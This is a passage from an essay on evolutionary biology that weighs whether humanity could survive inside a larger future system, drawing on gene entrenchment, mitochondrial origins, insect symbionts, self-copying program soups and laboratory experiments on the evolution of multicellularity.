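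The calculation assumes that the dependents break independently, which real ones often won't. If all hundred rely on the same feature of the old part, a change will tend to break all of them or none, and the probability that they all keep working could be as high as 0.95. Organisms can also survive with a few broken parts, particularly if they have spares. The figure of 0.006 is therefore only an illustration, though in the simplest models Wimsatt and Schank describe, the chance that a change is an improvement also falls exponentially as dependents accumulate.

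Wimsatt and Schank tested the idea by modifying a simulation by the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman. Kauffman had a computer breed populations of 100 small gene networks, mutating their connections at random and favouring networks that stayed close to the original wiring. Losing any connection carried the same penalty, and after 1,000 generations about 45 percent of the original connections were gone. Wimsatt and Schank made the penalty larger for connections with more parts downstream. Their networks still lost about half of their connections, but almost all the lost connections had few parts downstream. The simulation shows that fairly small differences in harm can decide which parts survive. It can't show that real organisms work this way, because Wimsatt and Schank built the link between dependents and harm into the model.

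Wimsatt and Schank acknowledge that early development varies more than expected in real embryos of amphibians, sea squirts and sea urchins. The earliest steps should vary least between species, because more of the other steps depend on them than on any later step. Wimsatt and Schank suspect that duplicate parts, backups and modular construction account for at least some of these exceptions, since all three reduce how much depends on any one part.

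A designer can escape the limit altogether by changing an old part and all hundred of the parts that depend on it in one step. Crick allowed for this when he wrote that a change to the genetic code would be highly disadvantageous unless many simultaneous mutations corrected the resulting mistakes. Those mutations can't be expected to occur together by chance, but biologists have begun to make such changes deliberately, which *Thawing out frozen metabolic accidents* describes as an attempt to "change the unchangeable". Koonin points out that bacteria with artificially altered codes can live. This suggests that other codes would work well enough, and that natural selection rarely reaches them because the intermediate organisms would do badly.

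This limits the incorporation argument. If people became as entrenched in some larger system as the genetic code is in cells, that would protect them against blind, piecemeal change, but much less against someone or something able to redesign the whole system. Still, human engineers often keep old technology because so much depends on it.

### What organisms lose

Survivorship bias also affects lists of ancient parts, but biologists can infer some of what organisms lost by comparing living genomes. If distantly related species share a gene, their common ancestor probably had it, and descendants without it probably lost it.

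*Genome reduction as the dominant mode of evolution* (Wolf and Koonin, 2013) reviews many such reconstructions. The last common ancestor of today's archaea had roughly 2,500 genes, more than most archaea have now. The bacteria that sour milk belong to a group whose ancestor had about 3,000 genes, and many of them now have 1,300 to 1,800. Animals and plants seem to lose fewer genes than other eukaryotes, but even they lack about a fifth of the ancestral genes identified in *Naegleria*, a single-celled eukaryote.

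Wolf and Koonin conclude that genomes typically grow in short bursts, often when a major new group appears, and then shrink slowly over much longer periods. They call shrinkage "dominant" in the sense that lineages spend more time losing genes than gaining them. Vertebrates, including our own ancestors, are an exception. Wolf and Koonin also say that the data are too sparse to estimate the overall balance accurately.

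The losses they describe broadly fit the idea of entrenchment. Bacteria that live permanently inside other cells can lose up to 95 percent of their genes (mitochondria have lost even more), but they tend to keep the ones for core functions. Once a bacterium loses one gene in a pathway, the rest may become useless and disappear in a burst. Dependence therefore protects a part that others need, but puts those others at risk if that part is lost.

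A species can also lose an entrenched part when it changes how it lives. Fruit bats eat very little fat, and *A genomics approach reveals insights into the importance of gene losses* lists genes for digesting fat among those they have lost. Fish, shrimps and salamanders that live in permanently dark caves have repeatedly lost their eyes. Mexican cavefish embryos still start to build eyes, which then degenerate. Eyes had been useful to the ancestors of these animals for hundreds of millions of years, and fish in sunlit rivers still depend on them to find food and avoid predators. In the dark, eyes have no use, so mutations that damage them do little harm, and not having to maintain them saves energy.

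Some genes that look essential also turn out to be dispensable. *Oikopleura*, a tiny marine relative of sea squirts, has a heart but lacks a gene that seemed critical to trigger heart tissue development. In Quanta Magazine's *By Losing Genes, Life Often Evolved More Complexity*, the biologist Cristian Cañestro compares this to finding a car with no wheels. *Oikopleura* has also lost all of its central Hox genes, yet it keeps the basic body plan of its group. *A new evolutionary scenario marked by massive gene loss and expansion* (2025) reports that Cañestro's team at the University of Barcelona has since proposed that lineages can go through massive gene loss and then duplicate some of the genes that remain.

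Organisms can lose genes even while becoming more complex. *Gene loss during a transition to multicellularity* (Jiménez-Marín, Rakijas and colleagues, 2023) compared six species of volvocine algae, a group that ranges from single cells to multicellular bodies with specialised cells. It found that the algae gradually lost genes while putting a few key ones to new uses. The combination premise may hold for these algae, since their bodies did arise from cells that came together, but some of the earlier genes were lost in the process.

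### From RNA to DNA and proteins

The largest replacement of old parts may have come near the beginning of life. In modern cells, DNA stores the genes and proteins do most of the chemical work. According to the RNA world hypothesis, RNA once did both. *The Origin of Genetic Heredity*, by Nunes Palmeira, Lane and Pomiankowski, calls this the dominant view of how genetic heredity arose. *On the Uniqueness of the Standard Genetic Code* places the RNA world within the period from about 4.2 billion to 3.6 billion years ago. Nobody has found a living cell that uses RNA alone for both jobs, so if such cells existed, they have either died out or changed beyond recognition.

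Every cell still contains RNA. It carries copies of genes to the ribosome, and the part of the ribosome that joins amino acids into proteins is made of RNA. If the hypothesis is right, DNA and proteins took over wherever they could do so gradually, while RNA kept the job of joining amino acids, which every protein depends on. We would expect this from entrenchment, though RNA may also have stayed because it does that job well. On this account, the RNA organisms themselves were replaced, but parts of them survived.

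### The triune brain

Jacob's last example of tinkering is outdated. Following the neuroscientist Paul MacLean, he described the human brain as an old structure for emotions and bodily drives with a newer structure for thought, the neocortex, placed on top. He compared this to adding a jet engine to an old horse cart. MacLean's full theory, the "triune brain", divided the brain into three layers that came from reptiles, early mammals and later mammals. Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* explains that MacLean thought of them as semi-independent brains, each with its own intelligence, memory and subjective experience.

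According to *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, neurobiologists long ago gave up the idea that brains evolved by adding new structures over old ones, although introductory psychology textbooks still repeat it. MacLean's version of this idea would have been an excellent model for the incorporation argument, because it implied that each of us has a reptile's brain inside our own, more or less intact and with a mind of its own. But his "reptilian" layer was based on the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that, according to Scientific American, the earliest jawed fish already had.

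In *Molecular diversity and evolution of neuron types in the amniote brain* (2022), researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research catalogued the neurons of the Australian bearded dragon, a lizard, by the genes active in each cell and compared them with data from mice. The work covered more than 280,000 cells and 233 types of neuron, according to the Max Planck Society's *Dragons and brain evolution*. The lizard and mouse lineages separated about 320 million years ago. They share broad classes of neurons that probably come from their common ancestor, but both have evolved new types within those classes. Most areas of the brain contain a mixture of old and new types, so the brain can't be divided into an ancestral part and a later addition.

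Mammals did evolve a new brain region, the neocortex. Quanta Magazine's *Gene expression in neurons solves a brain evolution puzzle* (2023) reports that it is built from types of neuron with no known precedent in ancestral animals. MacLean wrongly supposed that the rest of the brain had stopped evolving. According to the same article, seemingly ancient regions kept evolving too, as new types of cells rewired them. Agüera y Arcas's Russian dolls are misleading in a similar way, since a small doll doesn't change when someone puts it inside a bigger one.

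The evidence therefore suggests that only some old parts persist. Parts that much else depends on can last for billions of years if no series of small, workable steps leads to a substitute. Parts with few dependents are often lost, and those that remain may change along with everything around them. If a later civilisation depended on something human as heavily as cells depend on the ribosome, it might be a language or a way of writing numbers, and that could remain in use after the last person had died.

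## Symbiosis that ends in a single organism

A mitochondrion descends from a whole bacterium, and in most species it still has some DNA of its own. That makes it the best precedent for the idea that humanity could live on inside something larger.

The American biologist Lynn Margulis made the modern case for this origin in *Origin of Eukaryotic Cells* (1970). She proposed that mitochondria, and the chloroplasts that carry out photosynthesis in plants, began as free-living bacteria that settled inside other cells and lost the ability to live anywhere else. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2026) summarises her broader view that symbiogenesis, and not merely gradual mutation and selection, is a main cause of the major transitions. Biologists now accept her account of mitochondria and chloroplasts, but most don't accept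 the broader view.

### How the complex cell arose

Mitochondrial genes most closely resemble those of the alphaproteobacteria, a large group that includes the bacteria that cause typhus. All eukaryotes use much the same machinery to bring proteins into their mitochondria, which suggests the merger happened only once.

Every known living eukaryote probably descends from a cell that had mitochondria. Some biologists once thought they had found exceptions. Karnkowska and Hampl (2016), in *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*, describe several microbes from places with little oxygen, such as the gut parasite *Giardia*, that seemed to have no mitochondria. In 1995 Clark and Roger found genes for mitochondrial proteins in one of them, and other researchers later found shrunken remnants of mitochondria in all of them. If the host had close relatives that never took in the bacterium that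 became the mitochondrion, nobody has found a living descendant of theirs.

The host was most likely one of the Asgard archaea, a group biologists discovered in the last dozen years or so. Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, compared widespread eukaryotic proteins with those of tens of thousands of bacteria and archaea to find the closest relatives of each protein family. In the 4,290 protein clusters with the clearest results, Asgard archaea accounted for about half of the total statistical weight. The alphaproteobacterial share was small and mostly involved energy production and the assembly of iron–sulphur clusters, small groups of atoms that many proteins need to work. The remaining ancestry was scattered across many kinds of bacteria.

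Biologists still disagree about the order of events. On one view, the merger came early and its extra energy made everything else possible, including the nucleus. On the other, the host was already complex when it acquired the bacterium. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, tested these views by dating gene duplications. Two copies of a gene start to diverge once the duplication has happened, so the difference between them, calibrated with fossils, gives a rough date. The 135 gene families in the study imply the following sequence:

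- About 3 billion years ago, the host's lineage separated from its closest known archaeal relatives.
- Over the next several hundred million years, it acquired an elaborate internal skeleton, internal membranes and a nucleus.
- By about 2.2 billion years ago, the merger with the bacterium was under way.
- About 1.7 to 1.8 billion years ago, the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes existed.

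Kay and colleagues reject the early merger. A reply, *Eukaryogenesis* (2026), grants that they may well be right but calls the rejection premature because it rests on a single type of analysis. Kay and colleagues also date the merger indirectly, from when genes of alphaproteobacterial origin began to duplicate.

Even the number of partners is uncertain. Eukaryotic membranes are made of bacterial-type lipids, which differ from those of archaea. Either the archaeal host's descendants changed their membrane chemistry or, in some models, another bacterium engulfed the archaeon before the ancestor of mitochondria arrived.

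### What happened to the bacterium's genes

Karnkowska and Hampl estimate that the bacterium lost 1,000 to 3,000 genes or passed them to its host, so it probably started with at least that many. Human mitochondria have 37, or between 1 and 4 percent of the original number. Thirteen of these code for proteins, and the other 24 code for RNA molecules that help make those proteins.

Most of the reduction happened early. According to *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* (2024), the mitochondria of the last common ancestor of eukaryotes had genes for at least 69 proteins. *MitoCOGs* (2014) reports that the largest set in any living eukaryote is 66 genes, in single-celled organisms called jakobids, and that even the simplest known alphaproteobacteria have far more.

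Some of the missing genes moved to the nucleus. A piece of mitochondrial DNA ended up in one of the host's chromosomes and acquired the signals that switch nuclear genes on. The cell could then make the gene's protein outside the mitochondrion and import it, with a short stretch of the protein directing it there. After that, the mitochondrion could lose its own copy of the gene without harm.

This textbook account covers only a minority of the genes. Many others were lost, and host proteins took over many of their functions. Karlberg, Canbäck and colleagues (2000), in *The Dual Origin of the Yeast Mitochondrial Proteome*, examined more than 400 nuclear genes for mitochondrial proteins in yeast. Only a tenth clearly came from the alphaproteobacterial ancestor, and half had no recognisable relatives in bacteria. *Keeping mtDNA in Shape between Generations* (2014) reports that in mice and humans,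 about 35 percent of the mitochondrial proteins encoded in the nucleus closely match proteins in *Rickettsia*. The criteria differ, so the true share is hard to determine, but neither figure is close to a majority.

Mitochondria descend in an unbroken line from a bacterium, although the host now supplies most of their proteins, many of which did not originate in that bacterium. This is still incorporation, but it is close to the survival of parts.

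### What a lasting merger requires

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) writes that an egalitarian transition, which unites unrelated partners, requires that their reproductive interests align and that they develop a joint system of heredity. In practice, a lasting merger seems to require that the partners pass to offspring together, that each depends on the other, and that neither has a better substitute available.

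Aphids show how the first two work. They live on plant sap, which contains very little of some amino acids that animals need. Bacteria called *Buchnera* make these amino acids inside special cells in the aphid's body, and mothers pass the bacteria to their young. *Heritable symbiosis* (Bennett and Moran, 2015) reports that this arrangement has lasted 150 million years and that almost all 5,000 aphid species still have it.

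*Buchnera* leaves descendants only if its aphid does, so selection generally favours bacteria that keep aphids healthy. A microbe that can move to a new host depends less on the old one's survival. But inherited bacteria can still conflict with their hosts. A mutant bacterium that stops making nutrients and divides faster could replace the others within one aphid family, even though that family would then have fewer young. Some inherited bacteria also make their hosts produce more daughters than sons, which helps the bacteria spread because sons usually don't pass them on.

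*Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* (Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova, 2026) models partners that cannot live apart and finds that the relationship usually shifts towards exploitation by the symbiont. This is especially likely if each host cell contains many symbionts or if symbionts sometimes move between hosts. The host meanwhile evolves to extract more from the symbiont, often leading to a stalemate. These results are theoretical, but Lynch and colleagues also note that there is little direct evidence that both partners benefit in most such relationships.

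Mutual dependence is also weaker evidence of benefit than it seems. Aphids without their *Buchnera* bacteria produce few or no young, even when their diet supplies enough nutrients. Over 150 million years, aphids accumulated mutations that are harmless while the bacteria are present but would be harmful without them. Bennett and Moran call this addiction and note that hosts can become addicted even to a harmful microbe if it is always present. Two partners may therefore be unable to separate even though at least one would have done better if the partnership had never formed.

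The hardest condition to meet for long is that no better substitute exists, because a host needs a job done and another organism may be able to do it.

### Decay and replacement

*Buchnera* lives in small, isolated populations, where slightly harmful mutations can spread by chance. It doesn't exchange genes with other bacteria, and without recombination, the mixing of DNA from different individuals, it can't easily rebuild an undamaged genome. *Extended genomes* describes this process, known as Muller's ratchet, and adds that heat-sensitive *Buchnera* proteins may restrict where aphids can live.

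Bennett and Moran describe a spiral in which the host evolves ways to make up for the symbiont's failings, which lets the symbiont lose even more genes. Many long-established insect symbionts have fewer than 300 genes, and some have fewer than 150. Gene loss can also endanger the host. If a food plant supplies a nutrient, the symbiont may lose the genes for making it, and the insect can no longer return to other plants. If that plant becomes rare, the insect may die out and take its symbiont with it.

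The host may also replace one symbiont with another. Cicadas also feed on sap, and many have two ancient bacterial symbionts, *Sulcia* and *Hodgkinia*, which supply different nutrients. Matsuura, Moriyama and colleagues examined 219 insects from 24 Japanese species in *Recurrent symbiont recruitment from fungal parasites in cicadas* (2018). All 24 species had *Sulcia*, but only nine still had *Hodgkinia*, whose genome was broken into pieces. The other 15 had a yeast-like fungus instead.

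The family tree of these fungi showed that they were former parasites, because they were mixed in among species of *Ophiocordyceps* that infect and kill cicadas. Matsuura and colleagues sequenced the genome of one and found that it could probably make almost all amino acids and vitamins, more than enough to replace what *Hodgkinia* had provided.

Some of the 15 species without *Hodgkinia* inherited the loss from a shared ancestor, so there were fewer than 15 separate losses. Matsuura and colleagues estimate at least three and probably more. *Sulcia* has persisted much better, with a history inside insects of up to 260 million years, but it can be replaced too. *Fungal and bacterial endosymbionts of eared leafhoppers of the subfamily Ledrinae* (Nishino, Tanahashi and colleagues, 2016) reports that a fungus has taken its place in some leafhoppers.

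A newcomer that colonizes a host more successfully may be able to displace the existing symbiont even if it doesn't serve the host better. *Symbiotic Escherichia coli strains can better colonize host stinkbugs* (2026) compared a stinkbug's natural symbionts with *E. coli* that had evolved into a useful partner in the laboratory. The *E. coli* could outcompete natural symbionts inside the insect, although females carrying it laid fewer eggs than those with the natural symbionts that researchers can grow in culture. In the wild, selection among the insects would work against such a takeover.

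Mitochondria have persisted far more reliably. Biologists know of one lineage that has lost them completely in roughly two billion years. Karnkowska, Vacek and colleagues (2016), in *A Eukaryote without a Mitochondrial Organelle*, sequenced the genome of *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animal guts. They searched its 16,629 predicted genes in several ways and found none for the proteins characteristic of mitochondria. To check that their methods worked, they also looked for proteins of the Golgi apparatus, another cell structure nobody had seen in this organism, and found many.

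*Monocercomonoides* has no mitochondrion and gets its energy by breaking down sugar elsewhere in the cell. Some of its relatives get their energy the same way but still keep a shrunken mitochondrion, in many cases probably because it makes iron–sulphur clusters. *Monocercomonoides* makes these clusters with genes that its ancestors acquired from bacteria. A free-living relative has the same genes and still has a reduced mitochondrion, so the genes were probably acquired before the mitochondrion was lost. Novák, Treitli and colleagues (2023) confirmed in *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* that three related species also lack mitochondria, and traced the loss to a common ancestor about 100 million years ago.

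Mitochondria are known to have been lost only once in two billion years, probably because they became entrenched. Those are very good odds for a component, but people discuss this merger because it lasted. Insect symbioses are younger and more numerous, so biologists can see some of the failures, and the record is mixed. A person hoping to become the mitochondrion of a future civilisation would need a reason to expect that rather than the fate of *Hodgkinia*.

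### Programs that copy themselves

Agüera y Arcas also finds support for symbiogenesis in his team's soup of computer programs. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard version with 131,072 tapes of 64 bytes each. The tapes run in random pairs, in rounds called epochs, and can rewrite each other. In this version, ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. The setup includes no reward for copying.

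Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs in 40 percent of 1,000 runs, and about as often without random mutation. The copiers were rarely there from the start. Only 3 of 1,000 runs showed a takeover within the first 128 epochs, compared with 22 percent when the team planted one working copier in the soup. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. Their paper hardly mentioned mergers, but Agüera y Arcas emphasized the symbiogenesis interpretation in his later book and talks.

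A follow-up that he co-authored has since weakened that interpretation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a test that recognises a copier as soon as it appears, whereas the earlier study had to wait for a takeover. They then compared different ways of producing new programs:

| Source of new programs | Average number tested before the first copier |
|---|---|
| Programs running in pairs, as in the original soup | 5 million |
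| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| Random changes to 1 byte in 200, with a further adjusted mix of bytes | 1.9 million |

Interaction does better than blind chance by a factor of about six, but chance finds copiers about ten times faster than the soup did when half the bytes are instructions. Someone who knew what copiers need chose that mix, though it is only a crude hint.

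Knierim and colleagues also tested mergers directly. They counted a merger when a program copied, in one go, neighbouring bytes that no program had copied together before, and they cancelled any interaction whose merger built on too many earlier ones. Copiers still appeared, only somewhat later under the tightest limits that allowed any mergers, but they no longer took over. This may be partly because the rule also cancels much of the copying they need to spread. Knierim and colleagues still believe that living things benefit greatly from recombining genes, but they no longer regard this soup as a good model of that process.

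Copiers spread by overwriting other programs, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call "food". In one run, they gave each of the roughly 8 million starting bytes a unique label to track which ones left copies. About 3 million labels remain in a soup like this if copiers don't take over. When copiers took over, the number of labels suddenly collapsed and a few came to dominate.

The copiers were often short-lived. In the run with labels, a different family of copiers replaced the first one. In another experiment, which used the instructions of a real computer chip, several kinds of copier coexisted until a more robust kind spread across the grid. Some soups kept a variety of copiers for a long time. But the number of tapes is fixed, whereas on Earth a new organism can sometimes live where nothing lived before. This difference matters a great deal, because the fixed number of tapes determines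 in advance whether a powerful newcomer leaves room for the others.

The computer pioneer Nils Aall Barricelli tried something similar in 1953. In his simulation, which Ashford and colleagues have repeated, numbers copied themselves along a row of 512 cells and sometimes formed groups that reproduced together. Barricelli concluded that copying and mutation were not enough and that symbiosis was also needed. However, his rules rewarded association by giving a number an extra copy when it landed where another had been. Parasites also appeared, and some killed their hosts. In worlds with the same rules everywhere, groups formed but evolution did not stay open-ended.

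### Is merger the main source of complexity?

On the standard view, most complexity comes from mutation, gene duplication and selection. Mergers play a smaller part, though a few have had enormous effects. Agüera y Arcas considers this view only half of the story.

The complex cell should be his best example, but the recent evidence is awkward for him. Kay and colleagues estimate that 85 percent of the duplications they dated in genes of archaeal origin came before the merger. This is partly because the host's lineage had existed for a long time by then. On their dates, the merger came about 60 percent of the way through the period between the lineage's separation from other archaea and the last common ancestor of eukaryotes, so a steady rate of duplication would put only about 60 percent of the duplications before it. Unless their dates are badly wrong, much of what makes a eukaryotic cell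 complex arose inside one lineage by duplication and divergence. The study leaves out genes that exist only in eukaryotes, which might show a different pattern.

Merger can give an organism a new, fully working ability in one step, and Bennett and Moran compare acquiring an inherited symbiont to a mutation of major effect. Insects that could not live on sap without their symbionts diversified into more than 20,000 species of leafhoppers and 13,000 of planthoppers. But a symbiont doesn't guarantee success. A related group of about the same age, also with an essential symbiont, has only about 24 species, probably because they feed on certain mosses. Mitochondria may also have supplied the energy that later complexity required, but that question remains open.

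Even so, a merger can only combine abilities that already exist. The bacterium's ancestors had evolved its way of using oxygen to produce energy by mutation and selection. Long after the merger, duplication kept producing new parts, including the genes behind many types of cell in the vertebrate brain. Symbiogenesis seems to cause very large changes occasionally, while slower processes account for most of the evolution before and after.

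A gene can move into a new genome while the organism it came from stays outside and dies. So even if Agüera y Arcas counted the scattered bacterial genes in eukaryotes as small mergers, they would add little support to the incorporation argument.

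## Multicellularity and what becomes of the cells

An animal's cells are more plausible examples of surviving earlier forms than mitochondria are. Each came from the division of an older cell, in an unbroken series that goes back to cells living on their own more than 600 million years ago. Most still have a full set of genes, and many can grow and divide in a dish.

Bodies arose through fraternal transitions, though Agüera y Arcas counts them as a case of symbiogenesis. The cells of a body are usually genetically identical, which explains much of what they do for the body, including why nearly all of them die without descendants.

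### From a clump to a body

A body begins with cells that stay together, usually because daughter cells fail to separate after division. Even a simple clump may be too big for a predator to swallow, or may feed more efficiently. Yeast splits table sugar into simpler sugars within its cell wall but outside the cell membrane, and most of these drift away before the cell can absorb them. Cells in a clump pick up some of what their neighbours lose. *Multicellular group formation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* describes experiments in which scarce sugar favoured multicellular yeast.

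A clump of cells isn't yet an evolutionary individual. Selection can act on clumps only if they produce new clumps that resemble them. This seems to require abilities that only selection on clumps could have produced, but *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* describes how the surroundings can impose group reproduction instead. In the standard illustration, each reed in a pond supports a separate mat of cells, and when one mat dies, cells from another can colonise the empty reed. The mats then have parents and offspring before the cells have evolved any trait for group reproduction.

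Once groups reproduce, selection can favour a division of labour among their cells. The most important division is between the germ line, the cells that can produce the next generation, and the soma, the rest of the body. The biologist Richard Lenski explains in National Geographic's *How I became we, which became I again* that somatic cells die with us, while the germ line is "in some sense, immortal" as long as each body it builds reproduces. Your liver cells descend from ancestors going back billions of years, but their lineage will end when you die.

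Simple multicellularity has evolved at least 25 times, according to an estimate in Scientific American's *Test Tube Yeast Evolve Multicellularity*. Complex multicellularity is much rarer. *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj et al., 2023) lists five lineages that have it: animals, plants, fungi, red algae and brown algae.

### Hamilton's rule

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of itself, so it's puzzling that a cell should evolve to stop reproducing. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when this can happen. Suppose that a gene variant causes its carrier to help another at some cost to itself. The variant will spread if

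*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result, and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry the same variant than a random member of the population. It is 1 for clones, one half for full siblings and close to 0 for strangers.

A cell that could leave 10 descendants might give them all up to help other cells. If those cells are clones, natural selection favors the sacrifice when they together leave more than 10 extra descendants. Siblings would have to leave more than 20, and cells with a relatedness of 0.01 more than 1,000. If relatedness is exactly 0, no benefit is large enough.

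A gene that makes some cells give up reproduction can persist among clones because the cells that do reproduce carry it too. It has no such effect in those cells because a cell's position in the embryo helps determine which of its genes are active.

Relatedness isn't enough, because *b* must still exceed *c*. A sterile cell must do something useful enough to make up for the offspring it doesn't have, which is presumably why many clonal clumps have no sterile cells.

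Unrelated organisms can cooperate too, as long as each gains from it, but Hamilton's rule gives no reason to expect one to evolve to give up its own reproduction for the others. Mitochondria fit this well, since they still divide and pass to the next generation in eggs. A host may be able to stop its partner from reproducing, but that would be coercion, and selection would favour partners that could resist it.

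### Snowflake yeast

Biologists can now watch the early steps toward multicellularity in the laboratory. For *Experimental evolution of multicellularity* (2012), Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues grew ten populations of baker's yeast, which normally lives as single cells, in shaken tubes of broth. Once a day they let each tube stand for 45 minutes, then transferred only the cells in the lowest hundredth of the liquid to a fresh tube. After a week they replaced the wait with a few seconds in a centrifuge. Clumps sink faster than single cells, so they were more likely to reach the next tube.

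After 60 transfers, branching clusters that the team called snowflakes dominated all ten populations. They had a 34 percent advantage over single cells when the team selected for settling, but seemed to do about 10 percent worse without that selection.

*Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* reports that a single mutation, the loss of the gene *ACE2*, makes yeast grow in snowflake-shaped clusters because daughter cells stay attached to their mothers. When a branch breaks off, all its cells descend from the one at its base, so any mutants soon end up in clusters of their own. The clusters stay largely clonal because of their shape, without any means of detecting or punishing cells that don't cooperate.

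Snowflakes also have a life cycle. A small cluster only grows. Once it passes a minimum size, it sheds pieces less than half as big as itself, and these have to grow before they shed pieces of their own. Ratcliff and colleagues then selected some clusters more strongly by giving them only 5 minutes to settle. After 35 more transfers, these clusters were more than twice as large when they reproduced, so selection had changed the life cycle of the cluster, which a single cell doesn't have.

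Some of the cells began to die in a way that helped the cluster. Yeast cells, like ours, can undergo apoptosis, an orderly form of self-destruction. In an early snowflake strain, about 0.2 percent of cells were undergoing it. The rate later rose, though never above 2 percent, and was highest in the populations that settled fastest. Dead cells seem to serve as breaking points. Among pieces that contained any dead cells, the cell at the point of separation was dead 76 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent expected by chance. The sample was only 17 pieces, but an experiment supported the conclusion. When Ratcliff and colleagues used acetate to induce more cell death in an early strain, its clusters shed smaller pieces. A large cluster can produce more small pieces than large ones, and the small ones grow faster, so the dying cells help their clones leave more descendants, though they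 leave none themselves.

Baker's yeast has multicellular ancestors among the fungi, so the experiment may have revived an old ability. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* reports that the same selection produced clusters in all ten populations of a dairy yeast within ten rounds, but that species has the same fungal ancestry. Green algae with no known multicellular ancestors are a better test. In *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation*, two of five algal populations living with a predator became multicellular within 50 weekly transfers, and none of the populations without one did. So the first steps towards multicellularity don't require multicellular ancestors, though they may be easier with them.

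Clusters also do not always displace single cells. In the dairy yeast, some single cells persisted among the clusters as free riders.

#### Up to visible size

Bozdag and colleagues began a longer experiment in 2018 with 15 populations of snowflake yeast. Five could not use oxygen, five depended on it, and five could live either way. After 600 daily rounds of selection for size, or about 3,000 generations, the clusters in all five populations that couldn't use oxygen were visible to the naked eye, and their average size had grown from roughly 100 cells to 450,000. The other ten populations stayed microscopic, probably because oxygen was scarce and only cells near the surface of a large cluster could get enough of it.

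The large clusters hold together because their cells became longer and their branches grew around one another, so a branch can snap without falling off. The earliest clusters were weaker than gelatin, while the later ones are about as strong and tough as wood. The individual cells did not become measurably stiffer, so the strength comes from how they are arranged.

The team also checked whether the large clusters were several small ones stuck together. They grew red and green versions of one strain in the same liquid, and all 70 clusters they examined were a single colour, so even at this size the cells in each cluster were clones.

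The experiment has since passed 1,000 days. *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment* (Tong, Datta and colleagues, 2025) reports that in all ten populations studied, cells with four copies of each chromosome instead of two had become dominant by day 50. In earlier laboratory studies, yeast with four copies typically went back to two within a few hundred generations. Here the doubled genomes lasted for nearly 5,000 generations because they make cells larger and longer, which makes the clusters larger too.

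None of these yeasts has anything like an animal's tissues, and their cells specialise in reproduction only in the loose sense that some die while others go on reproducing. The experiments show that the transition can begin quickly, but they provide little evidence about why the rest took so long or why so few lineages completed it.

### Staying together or gathering

Cells can also form a group by gathering. Social amoebae live alone in soil until they run short of food. Thousands then crawl together into a slug, which turns into a stalk topped with spores. About a fifth of the cells die to make the stalk. If several strains join the same slug, one of them can cheat by supplying fewer stalk cells and more spores.

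Hamilton's rule suggests that groups formed this way will not develop as far, because their members may not be close relatives. The biologists Roberta Fisher, Charlie Cornwallis and Stuart West tested this in 2013 by comparing many multicellular species. Species with clonal groups, which usually grow from one cell, had more cell types and were more likely to have sterile cells and to be unable to live outside a group. This is a correlation among living species, so something else about clonal lineages could explain the difference.

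*Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* comes closer to a direct test. It compared snowflake yeast with a strain whose cells gather into clumps, using 40 populations over 24 weeks of selection for settling. The clumping strain improved its settling speed 12-fold and the snowflakes only 1.3-fold. However, nearly all of the clumping strain's gain in fitness came from faster cell growth, while the snowflakes gained mainly from better survival of their clusters. Selection had shifted from cells to groups only in the snowflakes, whose clusters are clonal.

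### A germ line made of cheats

In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) tried to produce a life cycle from a conflict between cells of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In a still tube of broth, mutants that produce too much glue stick together and form a mat at the surface, where they can get oxygen. Making the glue uses some of each cell's resources. New mutants soon appear that make no glue but still benefit from the mat. As they multiply, the mat weakens and collapses.

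The team turned the cheats into the mat's only means of reproduction. Each cycle had the following steps:

1. One colony of glue-makers founded a mat, which had six days to grow. It had to remain intact and produce some cheats.
2. The team moved only the cheats to a new tube.
3. Within three days, some of the cheats' descendants had to mutate back into glue-makers.
4. A colony of the commonest glue-maker founded the next mat.

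The cycle at first depended on lucky mutations. When the team started 120 lines without replacing those that failed, every line had died out by the sixth generation. They then arranged another 120 lines in 15 populations of eight and replaced each failed line with a copy of a survivor from the same population. On average, about five of the eight failed each generation, so selection strongly favored lines that could complete the cycle.

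After ten generations the surviving lines left more offspring mats than their ancestors had, but each mat contained fewer cells. Hammerschmidt and colleagues see this as a sign that selection had begun to favour the collective at the expense of its cells. They also ran a control in which only glue-makers passed to the next tube and the cheats died out each time. Those lines improved too, but their cells also became more successful, which was enough to explain the improvement.

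One line evolved a genetic switch. A mutation had raised its mutation rate, and a run of seven identical DNA letters in a gene that controls the glue began to gain and lose a letter easily. Gaining a letter turned glue production off, and losing it turned production back on. The line now changed from mat to cheat and back fairly reliably as part of its development.

Whether the cells lost out depends on the time period considered. Hammerschmidt and colleagues measured the cells' success by their number in a mat after six days. Over many cycles, only cells in surviving lines have living descendants, so slower growth in the mat helped keep their lineages going. Biologists still disagree about whether the fitness of a group can really differ from that of its cells, or only seems to because the two are measured over different periods.

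The shift towards groups also depended on keeping the lines separate. When Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues let cells from different lines compete during the dispersal phase (*Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*), selection favoured fast-growing cells, and the traits that made groups successful declined.

### Ratcheting and the way back

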